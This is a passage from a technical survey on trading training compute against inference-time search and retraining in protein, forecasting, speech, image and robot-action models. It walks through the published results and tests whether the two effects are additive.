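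The similarity measure, TM-score, runs from 0 to 1. On a standard set of 1,120 test proteins, ESM3 averaged 0.816 alone and 0.881 with tree search. KW-Design, the best of the models trained specifically for inverse folding, averaged 0.858. Search therefore more than made up for ESM3's lack of specialised training. For short proteins, search raised ESM3's score from 0.668 to 0.768.

Trying more branches and searching deeper both improved the score, although the benefit of depth eventually levelled off. The designs also became less varied. ESM3's size and training stayed the same, so the experiment tests inference compute alone. However, the search optimised the same similarity score that the evaluation used. ProtInvTree also reduced the distance between corresponding atoms in the designed and target structures, but that measure relies on predicted structures too, so it is not an independent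 test.

*AMix-1* (2025), from a project led by Jiangtao Feng, uses an evolutionary method to improve a protein. It starts with an alignment of related natural proteins and records how often each amino acid appears at each position. The model uses this profile to propose new sequences, a verifier scores them, and the best ones form the profile for the next round. The model's parameters stay fixed because selection changes only its input.

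Feng and colleagues measured the budget in calls to the verifier. In real protein engineering, each call may be a laboratory test that takes weeks or months, which would limit the search much more than FLOPs do. The search kept improving with more calls, except where a score had already reached its maximum. It achieved the best final result on five of the six tasks. The tasks included matching a structure, changing the temperature or acidity at which an enzyme works best, and changing the reaction it speeds up.

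All six tasks used models as verifiers. The project's best-known laboratory result is a version of the gene-regulating protein AmeR with up to 50 times the natural activity. The researchers found it by directly testing 40 variants that the 650-million-parameter model generated using a profile of related proteins, not through this search. The experiment is evidence that the model's proposals are good, but it doesn't show much about whether a larger search budget helps.

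Feng and colleagues also trained models with 8 million to 1.7 billion parameters to recover protein sequences from noisy versions. At moderate noise levels, the models' loss followed a formula like Chinchilla's, but at some extreme levels the fitted benefit of a larger model fell to zero. The researchers did not vary training and verifier calls together.

As with Evo 2, search was less effective without the trained model. When random mutations replaced AMix-1's proposals, the designs quickly drifted from plausible proteins. Verifier-guided search therefore still depended on what the model had learned in training.

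### Combining pretraining with search

The contrast between training and search is clearer in the design of binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Generative methods train a model to produce binders directly. Hallucination methods adjust a sequence until a structure predictor gives it a high score, without using a trained generator. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026) likens generative methods to relying only on training and hallucination methods to relying only on inference. The comparison is loose, because hallucination also depends on the training of its structure predictor.

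Proteína-Complexa combines a pretrained generator with search. Experimentally measured structures of proteins bound together are scarce, so its developers made artificial training examples. They split predicted structures of single proteins into their separate domains and treated neighbouring domains as pairs. Grouping similar examples produced 3.5 million clusters. By comparison, the Protein Data Bank, the main archive of experimental structures, has about 225,000 entries, many of which are unsuitable as training examples.

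At inference, the system can use best-of-N, beam search or other methods, with structure predictors scoring the candidates. It had higher success rates than earlier hallucination methods at equal compute budgets, which suggests that a pretrained generator makes search more efficient. But the methods differ in much more than training compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect. Success was also measured by computational tests, which can't establish that a protein binds its target in a laboratory.

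*RosettaSearch* (2026) adds search at inference without retraining any model. Language models proposed changes to 400 weak sequences from LigandMPNN, a model that designs sequences for a given structure, and RosettaFold3 predicted how well the new versions would fold. The search raised the success rate, as judged by a structure predictor, by a factor of 2.5. Because the researchers chose weak designs, the improvement for typical LigandMPNN designs could be smaller.

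### Retraining the model for each protein

ProteinTTT, introduced in *One Protein Is All You Need* (2024), retrains a protein model on each sequence it analyses, whereas all the search methods above leave the model's parameters unchanged. It hides some amino acids in the sequence, trains the model to predict them, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps, such as 30. If the model produces confidence estimates, the method keeps the parameters from the step with the highest confidence. The model then makes its prediction, and the method restores the original parameters before the next protein.

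This method could count as either training or inference compute. It changes parameters, which makes it training in the usual sense. But the compute is used for one particular protein and leaves no lasting change in the model, so in a comparison of budgets it is closer to inference. The method takes substantial compute. If a training step takes three times the compute of a forward pass, 30 steps on one copy of a sequence take as much as 90 forward passes.

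Whether the compute for retraining counts as training or inference also depends on how often a researcher uses the adapted parameters. ProteinGym, a benchmark for predicting the effects of mutations, contains 2.5 million mutations across 186 proteins, so retraining once per protein can serve about 13,000 predictions on average. The compute would look even more like training if a laboratory kept the adapted model for later work on the same protein.

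Retraining sometimes helped more than other uses of inference compute. It raised ESMFold's average TM-score from 0.465 to 0.505 on 18 proteins that were difficult for the model. Making the same number of predictions from partly hidden versions of each sequence, without updating the parameters, gave 0.486. Retraining significantly improved seven of the 18 predictions and moderately worsened two. One protein's score rose from 0.29 to 0.92 after seven steps.

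In a small crossed experiment, ProteinGym tested smaller and larger models from three families, each with and without retraining. The scores are rank correlations between the predicted and laboratory-measured effects of mutations, so a higher score means the model orders the mutations more accurately.

| Model | Original score | Score with ProteinTTT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 35 million parameters | 0.3211 | 0.3407 | 0.0196 |
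| ESM2, 650 million | 0.4139 | 0.4153 | 0.0014 |
| SaProt, 35 million | 0.4062 | 0.4106 | 0.0044 |
| SaProt, 650 million | 0.4569 | 0.4583 | 0.0014 |
| ProGen2, 151 million | 0.3255 | 0.3591 | 0.0336 |
| ProGen2, 2.7 billion | 0.3724 | 0.3817 | 0.0093 |

In all three families, the smaller model gained more from retraining than the larger one, by a factor of 14 for ESM2 and of three to four for the other two. The effects of model size and retraining are therefore not additive on this scale. The researchers suggest that the larger models may already be close to the best score the benchmark allows.

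The interaction could disappear on a different scale, because the study tested only two levels of each budget. Model size is also an imperfect measure of training compute, and the same number of retraining steps takes more compute with a larger model. Even so, the study provides stronger evidence of how training and inference interact than the design studies do, because it tests several trained models and compares their predictions with laboratory data.

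The table also shows how far retraining can substitute for a larger model. Retraining closed about 72% of the gap between the two ProGen2 models, 21% of the gap for ESM2 and only 9% for SaProt. A single exchange rate between retraining and model size would therefore be misleading, even among protein models on the same benchmark.

Retraining helped most with proteins that have few known relatives. The original training data probably contained less information about these proteins, so the model had more to learn from the individual sequence. The benefit of extra inference compute may therefore depend on which proteins the training data covered, as well as how much compute training used.

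*recAMPLIFY* (2026) describes a looped model whose inference compute can vary for each protein without changing the model's parameters, because the user can choose the number of passes through the repeated layers after training. The best number differed between sets of laboratory measurements on different proteins, so the researchers wanted the model to learn how many passes each sequence needs. They designed the method for comparisons with a fixed amount of training data, which isolates the effect of the extra passes but does not show how that effect changes with more training. An experiment that varies both the amount of training and the number of passes could test this directly.

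## Time-series forecasting models

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as a shop's daily sales or a server's memory use. A pretrained forecasting model learns from a large collection of these series and can then forecast new ones without further training. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri et al., 2026) describes a typical family of such models, built by the monitoring company Datadog. For each future time step, a Toto model predicts nine quantiles. The 0.9 quantile, for example, is a value that the outcome should stay below 90% of the time. One forward pass normally produces the whole forecast, so using more inference compute requires running the model again on a different input.

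Khwaja and colleagues trained five sizes of Toto by the same method, on artificial series and Datadog's own measurements. *A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) recalculated the models' scores on BOOM, a benchmark of measurements from computer systems. The table gives two measures of error, and lower is better for both. MASE is the forecast's average error divided by that of a simple forecast that repeats the last seasonal cycle. CRPS compares the whole predicted distribution with the outcome.

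| Parameters | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.624 | 0.377 |
| 22 million | 0.601 | 0.363 |
| 313 million | 0.585 | 0.351 |
| 1 billion | 0.582 | 0.349 |
| 2.5 billion | 0.581 | 0.349 |

The three largest models were trained on the same amount of data, so the 2.5-billion-parameter model took about eight times the training compute of the 313-million-parameter one. That extra compute lowered MASE by only 0.7%.

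### Why forecasts are hard to verify

Nobody can check a forecast until the period it covers has passed, whereas a program can test a language model's code immediately. A reward model doesn't solve this problem because, as Choudhry and colleagues point out, it would need forecasts already scored against outcomes for the series in question, which a user usually doesn't have.

Majority voting relies on agreement, but forecasts from one model can agree because they share an error. In *Think Before You Forecast*, Liang, Hong and colleagues (2026) generated up to 80 candidate forecasts from each of six models. A 90% prediction range based on the spread of the candidates contained only 31.4% of outcomes.

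Their analysis also shows what averaging can and can't do. If forecasts Z₁, Z₂, ... have weights w₁, w₂, ... that sum to 1, the squared error of the weighted average is

Σ wᵢ·(error of Zᵢ)² − ½ Σ wᵢwⱼ(Zᵢ − Zⱼ)²

where the second sum runs over all pairs i and j. Suppose the true value is 10. Forecasts of 8 and 14 have an average squared error of 10, but their mean, 11, has a squared error of only 1. Forecasts of 13 and 15 agree more closely, yet their mean has a squared error of 16. Averaging removes only the part of the error on which the forecasts disagree.

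### Choosing forecasts by backtest

A forecaster can, however, test a method on the past. It pretends that an earlier date is the present, makes a forecast from the data before that date, and compares it with what happened next. This is a backtest. Choudhry and colleagues use backtests as the verifier in their method, Backtest-Gated Augmentation Averaging, published in November 2026. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and works as follows:

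1. The system prepares 51 alternative ways of making the forecast. Most alter the history, for instance by keeping only the most recent half, removing the seasonal pattern, or replacing the values with the changes between them. A few alter the forecast instead, such as by cutting off negative values.
2. The system samples up to 128 stretches of past data and picks three earlier dates in each. At each date, the model makes a forecast with every alternative, using only data from before that date.
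3. The system reverses each alteration, so that all the forecasts are in the original units, and measures the error of the median forecast.
4. It keeps up to three alternatives that beat the ordinary forecast by the most on average. If none does better, it uses the ordinary forecast alone.
5. For each new forecast, it runs the model in the ordinary way and with the selected alternatives, then averages the predicted distributions with equal weights.

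The score for an alternative g in step 4 is

ε(g) = (1/m) Σⱼ [Lⱼ(base) − Lⱼ(g)] / Lⱼ(base)

where m is the number of past stretches, Lⱼ(base) is the ordinary forecast's error on stretch j, and Lⱼ(g) is the alternative's error. Every stretch counts equally, whatever the size of its values. Suppose the ordinary errors on two stretches are 10 and 4, and an alternative's errors are 8 and 5. The alternative improves the first by 20% and worsens the second by 25%, so its score is −2.5% and the system rejects it, although its total error is lower.

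The system makes this selection once for each task, meaning a dataset with a given sampling frequency and forecast length, and reuses it for every forecast in the task. The relative slowdown therefore shrinks sharply as the number of forecasts grows. At the largest setting, selection takes 22,272 forward passes. A single forecast with Chronos-2, a model from Amazon, then takes 4.5 seconds instead of 0.014, or about 313 times as long. For 10,000 forecasts, the total is 14.3 seconds instead of 1.7, or about 8 times as long. The compute for selection looks more like training compute when many predictions share it, as with ProteinTTT's retraining for each protein.

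### Results and controls

Choudhry and colleagues tested four models on BOOM and two more general benchmarks, GIFT-Eval and fev-bench. Average error fell for every model on all three benchmarks, measured both by MASE and by the score for the whole distribution. They chose the alternatives and settings beforehand, using Chronos-2 on a small part of GIFT-Eval's validation data, and did not adjust them for the other models or benchmarks. The table shows the reduction in MASE.

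| Model | GIFT-Eval | BOOM | fev-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 0.97% | 4.39% | 5.02% |
| TiRex-2 | 0.45% | 3.54% | 1.26% |
| PatchTST-FM-R1 | 0.49% | 5.91% | 2.46% |
| Toto 2.0 (313 million parameters) | 0.69% | 1.67% | 1.25% |

These averages include many tasks where the method made forecasts worse. With Chronos-2, this happened on 30% to 39% of the tasks in each benchmark, though most of the losses were small. The backtest shows only that an alternative worked on past data, so it can't guarantee an improvement on future data.

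On BOOM, the 313-million-parameter Toto model with backtesting had a lower MASE than the ordinary 2.5-billion-parameter model (0.575 against 0.581). Its CRPS was slightly worse (0.350 against 0.349), possibly in part because the selection step uses only the error of the median forecast, not the rest of the distribution.

On GIFT-Eval, the full method used about 8.3 times the compute of a single pass through the smaller model. A single pass through the larger model uses about eight times as much compute as one through the smaller model, judging by parameter count. If the method used a similar amount of compute on BOOM, the two systems needed about the same inference compute there, but the smaller model had needed only an eighth of the training compute.

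The improvement does not come from extra forward passes alone. In an equal-compute comparison using Chronos-2 on GIFT-Eval, Choudhry and colleagues averaged the ordinary forecast with two others.

| How the two extra forecasts were chosen | Change in MASE |
|---|---|
| Best two in the backtest | −0.76% |
| Two at random from the same alternatives | +4.82% |
| Two made from copies of the history with slight random noise | +0.03% |

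Averaging all the alternatives without selection raised MASE by 4.97%, because many of them are poor for any given series and their errors outweigh the benefit of averaging. Almost all the value of this use of inference compute depends on the verifier.

A larger compute budget allowed more alternatives and backtests. For Chronos-2, using 2.4 times the compute of a single pass lowered MASE by 0.44%, and using 9.5 times lowered it by 0.97%. For TiRex-2, the smallest budget did not lower MASE, and the largest lowered it by 0.45%.

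### Choosing for a whole task or for one forecast

The best alternative varies between forecasts, but the system uses the same selection for a whole task. To measure how much this worsens the forecasts, Choudhry and colleagues used the 53 GIFT-Eval tasks with enough forecasts to split in half.

| Selection method | Reduction in CRPS across the four models |
|---|---|
| Up to three alternatives per task, chosen by backtest | 0.4–1.3% |
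| Best single alternative per task, chosen on one half and tested on the other | 1.4–4.1% |
| Best single alternative for each forecast, chosen after seeing the outcome | 17–19% |

The last figure greatly overstates what a real system could achieve. With about 50 forecasts, one will often land close to the outcome by luck, and nobody can identify it in advance. The middle row is a more realistic guide to how much selection for a whole task could improve, although a user wouldn't have the outcomes needed to make that choice either.

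Backtests are also much less informative about a single forecast than about a whole task. For Chronos-2, the correlation between the backtest's ranking of the alternatives and their actual ranking was typically 0.63 over a whole task but only 0.25 for one forecast. Averaging over many past stretches cancels out much of the noise in the ranking, but it can't show which alternative suits the next stretch, especially if the series has started to behave differently.

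Choosing separately for each series doesn't solve this, because a single series has less history to test on. On 41 tasks, Chronos-2's average improvement in MASE was 0.91% when the system pooled the backtests from all the series in a task, and 0.17% when it chose for each series separately.

### Diversified sampling

In an earlier study, *Diversified Scaling Inference in Time Series Foundation Models*, Hua, Liu and colleagues (January 2026) tried to improve forecasts without a backtest. They first drew up to 128 samples from each model and took the median. Error soon stopped falling because, as with majority voting, more samples can't correct a model whose predicted distribution is wrong.

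They then altered the history before each sample, for instance by adding random noise or shifting some values. This gives the model a wider range of possible forecasts, but some of them will be worse. Suppose an altered history gives a low error L_good with probability ρ and a high error L_bad otherwise, while the ordinary forecast has error L₀. If someone could always pick the best of N forecasts, altering the history would pay off on average once N exceeds

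N* = ln[(L_bad − L_good)/(L₀ − L_good)] / ln[1/(1 − ρ)]

If L_good is 0.8, L_bad is 1.4, L₀ is 1 and the chance of a good forecast is 10%, N* is about 10.4, so 11 samples are enough. But picking the best forecast requires knowing the future. Hua and colleagues report results both for this ideal choice, which they call "exact match", and for the median, which a real system can use. In this example, nine in ten forecasts are worse than the ordinary one, so their median would probably be worse too, however many samples the system drew.

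The choice of alteration therefore strongly affects accuracy. Appending random values to the end of the history raised the smallest Chronos model's squared error from 0.197 to 0.875 on ETTh1, a dataset of hourly measurements from an electricity transformer. Hua and colleagues dropped the two alterations that failed most often and recommend keeping the altered history very similar to the original. The backtest is a comparable selection step, run separately for each task using only past data.

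### What the experiments show about additivity

Choudhry and colleagues ran their method on only one size from each model family. For Toto, they have results for the 313-million-parameter model at several inference budgets but for the other sizes only at a single pass, so the results don't cover every combination of model size and inference budget. Datadog has released the weights of all five sizes, so researchers could test the missing combinations without training new models.

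Comparing the four families can't replace that experiment, because they also differ in architecture and training data, and Toto trained on the same kind of measurements that BOOM contains. The results don't consistently show that inference compute helps weaker models more. On BOOM, models with higher initial error always gained more from backtesting, but on fev-bench, Toto had the highest initial error and the smallest gain.

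Hua and colleagues compared five sizes of the original Chronos model. The table shows the squared error on ETTh1 when the forecast is the median of 128 samples, with and without random noise in the history.

| Parameters | Original history | With noise | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.1564 | 0.1406 | 10.1% |
| 20 million | 0.1523 | 0.1548 | −1.6% |
| 46 million | 0.1445 | 0.1441 | 0.3% |
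| 200 million | 0.1453 | 0.1431 | 1.5% |
| 710 million | 0.1481 | 0.1377 | 7.0% |

The largest model had the second-largest improvement, so the table doesn't support Hua and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit less. Noise made the 20-million-parameter model slightly worse. If that reversal held up, it would rule out additivity on any scale, but a 1.6% change on one dataset is too small to establish it. Both columns also use 128 samples, so the experiment tests how model size interacts with the variety of the samples, not with the amount of inference compute.

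Liang and colleagues come closer to a crossed experiment, since their six models include two sizes of Chronos-Bolt, small and base. Their method generates candidate forecasts by altering the history, adjusting the model's inputs and outputs with small trained networks, and showing the model similar episodes from the past. It then combines the candidates using weights learned from training data. Across the six models, squared error was 6.4% lower on average than with a single pass.

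| Way of combining 80 candidates | Change in squared error, small model | Change in squared error, base model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | −2.7% | −3.0% |
| Learned weights | −6.4% | −6.5% |
| Ensemble learning | −7.3% | −8.7% |
| Classifier that picks one candidate | +28.6% | +14.9% |

With equal or learned weights, error fell by nearly the same percentage for both model sizes, so the effects of model size and extra inference compute were close to additive on the logarithm of the error. The classifier reduced the small model's accuracy almost twice as much as the base model's, so the effects were far from additive on that scale. Whether the effects are additive therefore depends on how the system chooses among the candidates, even when the models and candidates are the same.

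## Speech, image and robot-action models

There is no single correct way to read a sentence aloud or draw a picture, so verifiers for speech and images measure only part of what people want, such as whether a voice matches a recording. Several studies of speech, images and robot movements come closer to crossed experiments than most work on proteins or forecasting, because they tested several models with different amounts of inference compute.

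### Training and search for speech synthesis

In *Llasa*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025) varied both training and inference compute for text-to-speech models. They started from Llama language models and trained them to continue a text with speech tokens. A separate network converts each second of audio into 50 such tokens and converts tokens back into audio. They trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 250,000 hours of Chinese and English speech, or about 45 billion tokens, and two more 1-billion-parameter models on 80,000 and 160,000 hours respectively.

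A linguist rated how well each model's speech fitted the meaning of the text. Larger models did much better on emotional passages, Chinese poetry and tongue twisters. Performance on rare Chinese characters, English compound nouns and foreign words improved mainly with more data, probably because a model needs recordings of such words to learn their pronunciation.

In the search experiments, each model had to speak a new text in the voice of a short recording. One verifier measured how similar the generated voice was to the recorded one. Beam search extended each of up to 16 partial clips by half a second in 16 different ways, then kept those closest to the target voice. This matched the voice better than best-of-N at the same budget, but the words became harder to recognise, sometimes harder than without any search. Ye and colleagues suspect that the surviving clips had become too alike.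 They got better results by using beam search for only the first two seconds, then choosing among complete clips. For that choice, they used Whisper, a speech-recognition model, and picked the clip it transcribed most accurately.

The table shows word error rates on a set of difficult sentences, with and without this combined search.

| Parameters | Training speech (hours) | Without search | With search | Fall in points | Errors removed |
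|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 80,000 | 17.11% | 7.22% | 9.9 | 58% |
| 1 billion | 160,000 | 16.73% | 6.35% | 10.4 | 62% |
| 1 billion | 250,000 | 12.13% | 5.24% | 6.9 | 57% |
| 3 billion | 250,000 | 13.37% | 5.39% | 8.0 | 60% |
| 8 billion | 250,000 | 11.09% | 4.38% | 6.7 | 61% |

Search removed about the same share of errors from all five models, so the effects of training and search were nearly additive on the logarithm of the error rate. These results don't support Ye and colleagues' claim that larger models generally benefit more from search. When the search optimised only the voice, voice similarity on the same sentences rose slightly less for the 8-billion-parameter model (0.125) than for the smallest-data model (0.141). The grid has only two levels of inference compute, so it can't show whether the pattern holds at other search budgets.

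Search also let the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the least data make fewer errors than the 8-billion-parameter model did without search, although the larger model's speech training used about 25 times as much compute. But the search considered 256 candidates at a time. Even with a model an eighth of the size, that takes roughly 32 times the compute the larger model uses to generate one clip, not counting the verifiers.

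Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs drifted towards what the verifiers score highly. After search, the models' English clips scored about 0.78 for voice similarity, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 0.734. Chinese clips scored at least 0.97 for emotional similarity, against 0.94 for genuine recordings. A synthetic voice can't really sound more like a person than that person does, so part of the gain must come from features that raise the score without making the voice more similar.

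The improvement in recognisable words is more convincing. Whisper both selected and scored the English clips, but a different recogniser, Paraformer, scored the Chinese ones, and search still cut the error rate on the ordinary Chinese test by 69% to 80%.

### Speech recognition with repeated layers

A speech recognition model can use extra inference compute without sampling or a verifier. *Test-Time Compute Scaling for ASR with Depth-Conditioned Looped Transformers* (Kaloga, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARM, which runs the same layers repeatedly, like the looped language and protein models described earlier.

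LARM has four transformer layers and normally runs them 12 times. After any pass, it can estimate which letter, if any, the speaker is pronouncing in each 40-millisecond stretch of audio. The next pass receives these estimates, shifted by one stretch, so it can use the letters that came before. The model adjusts its internal values according to the pass number, so the same parameters can do different work in early and late passes. Training measures the error only after every fourth pass, which leaves the passes in between free to refine the representation.

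The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, after training on 960 hours of speech. All the models have layers of the same width.

| Model | Parameters | Layers run in total | Error, clear recordings | Error, harder recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers, run once | 7.6 million | 4 | 14.07% | 29.82% |
| 16 separate layers | 28.9 million | 16 | 4.79% | 13.26% |
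| LARM, 4 layers run 12 times | 7.7 million | 48 | 4.59% | 11.75% |
| 48 separate layers | 85.7 million | 48 | 3.87% | 10.58% |

LARM had about a quarter of the parameters of the 16-layer model and slightly outperformed it, but ran three times as many layers. The model with 48 separate layers used about as much inference compute as LARM and was more accurate. When trained on only 100 hours of speech, however, LARM was more accurate than the 48-layer model, with an error rate of 11.34% on clear recordings against 12.24%. Sharing layers therefore seems most useful when training data are scarce.

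These models differ in training as well as inference, because LARM also runs its layers repeatedly during training. To isolate the effect of inference compute, Kaloga and colleagues trained models on the 100-hour dataset with different maximum numbers of passes through the layers, then stopped the trained models after different numbers of passes.

| Passes in training | Error after 4 passes | After 8 | After 12 | After the last pass |
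|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.07% | – | – | 14.07% |
| 8 | 14.22% | 12.07% | – | 12.07% |
| 12 | 15.20% | 11.57% | 11.34% | 11.34% |
| 20 | 16.95% | 11.83% | 11.17% | 11.02% |
| 24 | 20.05% | 14.33% | 13.52% | 13.34% |

The experiment varied the number of passes in both training and inference. Training with 20 passes instead of 8 made the model worse after four inference passes but better after eight, so the two effects can't be additive on any scale of accuracy. A likely reason is that training gives equal weight to each pass where the error is measured, so the fourth pass counts for half the total when training with 8 passes but only a fifth with 20.

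Training also limits how many passes are useful. LARM numbers its passes on a scale from 0 for the first to 1 for the last, so any pass beyond the trained maximum would give the layers a value not used in training. A user can stop early to save time, but the experiments give no reason to expect an improvement from continuing past the maximum. Raising the maximum before training helped only up to a point, and the model trained with 24 passes did worse than the 20-pass model at every stage. LARM also has no mechanism for determining when to stop, so it uses the same number of passes on easy and difficult recordings.

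### Searching for a better starting noise

Most image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it over a series of steps. More steps give a better image, but the improvement usually levels off after a few dozen. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) looked for a better way to use extra compute than adding steps. If the generator adds no further randomness during these steps, the starting noise determines the final image, and some samples of starting noise give better images than others.

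Ma and colleagues tested three ways of searching:

- Random search is best-of-N applied to images generated from separate starting noises.
- Local search begins with one starting noise, tries several close to it, moves to the best and repeats.
- Path search adds some noise back to partly finished images, removes it again in several different ways, and keeps the most promising versions.

The choice of verifier strongly affected the results. With FLUX.1-dev, a leading image generator at the time, choosing images for visual appeal raised the appeal score from 5.79 to 6.38 but slightly lowered the score for matching the text prompt. Choosing for the text match did the reverse. Both searches still raised an overall quality score from Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model not used in the selection. A combination of three verifiers raised it most, from 84.3 to 88.2. Local search and path search were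 less prone to exploit a verifier's errors because they stay close to images they have already found, but this also often limited their gains to less than those of random search.

Ma and colleagues tested search on three sizes of SiT, an image generator trained on the ImageNet photo collection. At small inference budgets, the middle-sized model with search beat the largest model without it. The smallest model started with much worse images, and search didn't improve them enough for it to catch up. The smallest would still be last if search improved all three models equally, so this result doesn't show that the effects of model size and search interact.

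The text-to-image model PixArt-Σ is much smaller than FLUX, but with search it scored 85.6 for overall quality, compared with 84.3 for a single FLUX image, while using about 9% as much compute. With 2.6 times the compute of a single FLUX image, PixArt-Σ reached 87.0. FLUX with a large search budget scored highest, at 88.2. A smaller model with search can therefore be a better use of inference compute. The comparison doesn't show how much training compute the search replaced, because the two models also differ in design and training data. It also omits PixArt-Σ without search, so part of the model's advantage may have nothing to do with search.

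In another experiment, Ma and colleagues combined search with extra training on human preferences. The training raised an image generator's preference score from 22.39 to 22.54, and adding search raised it to 23.54. They did not report search without the extra training, so we can't tell whether the two effects add.

Later work has made this kind of search more efficient. Cao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Inference-Time Compute for Diffusion Models via Global Scheduling of Denoising Trajectories*, analysed generators that add fresh noise at each step, where a system can compare several candidates before moving on. For small steps, comparing K candidates at step t improves the final score by approximately

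σ_t · a_K

where σ_t measures how sensitive the score is to the noise at that step, and a_K is the average value of the largest of K draws from a standard bell curve. With 4 candidates a_K is 1.03, and with 16 it is 1.77, so four times as many candidates increase the gain by only about 70%. The best plan gives each additional candidate to the step where it adds most. This matched the quality of an equal division among steps with 20% to 50% fewer runs of the network. The formula also shows when additivity would fail: if more training changes σ_t, it changes how much every extra candidate is worth.

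In *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) tested twelve rules for adapting the amount of computation on three video-generation models. None did better than using the same amount throughout. The rules recovered only 42% to 69% of the compute needed to generate and check the extra candidates.

### Sampling robot actions

Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot on the plate" and output a movement. *RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) measured how much these models could gain from repeated sampling. Each movement consists of seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The researchers took 1,000 situations from recorded demonstrations, generated up to 10,000 candidate movements for each, and measured the distance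 between the best candidate and the demonstrator's movement.

For four different models, the error e approximately followed a power law in the number of samples k:

log e = log a + b log k

With OpenVLA, an open 7-billion-parameter model, 10,000 samples reduced the error by 59.3%. If the power law held throughout, each tenfold increase in samples cut the error by about 20%. The effects of training and sampling would add on this scale if training left b unchanged, as with the power law for pass@k. The four models differ in architecture and data, so comparing them can't establish whether training changes b.

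The error should roughly follow a power law for geometric reasons. The distance from a target to the nearest of k random points in d dimensions shrinks as k^(−1/d), so with six continuous dimensions, ten times as many samples would cut the error by about 32%. The error may fall more slowly with OpenVLA because its candidates cluster around a wrong movement.

These figures assume a perfect verifier that already knows the demonstrator's movement. With such a verifier, choosing among just over 100 random movements beat a single output from OpenVLA. For practical use, Kwok and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter verifier on 20 million comparisons between movements. Using it to choose among 64 samples reduced OpenVLA's error by 21%. An earlier verifier, V-GPS, reduced the error by only 6%, and its choices became worse beyond eight samples. Kwok and colleagues also tried their verifier with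 three other models.

| Robot model | Error with one movement | Error with sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 0.196 | 0.166 | 15.3% |
| CogACT | 0.145 | 0.133 | 8% |
| SpatialVLA | 0.137 | 0.130 | 5.3% |

Octo, the weakest model, gained the most from sampling, both in absolute terms and as a percentage, so the effects of model and sampling on the logarithm of the error were not additive. Even with sampling, Octo did worse than either of the other models without it. The verifier may partly explain this pattern, since it can help less when a model's movements are already about as accurate as the verifier is.

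Smaller errors led to more completed tasks. On a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 35% to 60%, though each figure comes from only 40 trials. In simulation, it rose by about nine percentage points to 47.5%, but Kwok and colleagues tried several sample sizes and reported the best result for each task, which probably overstates the improvement.

Robot models are sensitive to wording, so a successor system, CoVer, generated eight versions of each instruction and five movements for each version. A verifier then chose the wording and the movement. In *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning*, Kwok, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe this approach as "orthogonal" to improving the robot model through training. In a small experiment, they also fine-tuned the robot model on reworded instructions and tested all four combinations of extra training and search.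 The table shows success rates in simulation, some of which are calculated from the differences they reported.

| Tasks | Robot model | Without search | With search | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Original | 41.5% | about 58% | about 16 |
| Familiar | Extra training | 44% | 65.5% | about 22 |
| Unfamiliar | Original | 29.7% | about 61% | about 31 |
| Unfamiliar | Extra training | about 49% | 62.0% | about 13 |

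Extra training increased the gain from search on familiar tasks but more than halved it on unfamiliar ones. The gain also rose on familiar tasks and fell on unfamiliar ones when measured as the share of failures removed. The two methods may overlap on unfamiliar tasks, since both help the robot model cope with unusual wording. "Orthogonal" is therefore accurate here only in the weak sense that a developer can use either method without the other. The comparison also isn't purely between training and inference, because CoVer's verifier needed its own training.

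Time limits these methods more than it limits most uses of language models, because the robot has to keep moving while the system chooses. RoboMonkey needs about 650 milliseconds to generate and check 16 movements, which allows 1.5 decisions per second. To save time, it samples a few movements from the robot model, fits a bell curve to them and draws the remaining candidates from that curve. CoVer prepares its reworded instructions before the robot starts and checks 16 movements in about 453 milliseconds, but the robot model alone produces one movement in 56 milliseconds. *RoVer* (2025) describes a verifier that also predicts which way to change a movement. Sampling in that direction worked better than making random changes with the same budget.

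World-action models predict what the camera will show after a movement, so a system can judge candidate movements by their expected results. *When Does Test-Time Search Help World Action Models?* (2026), an audit of such models, found that the evaluation can become less reliable as search increases, because longer computation exposes more of the test to a measurement failure in the simulator. The finding concerns one configuration, but such an error could make inference compute look more or less effective than it is.
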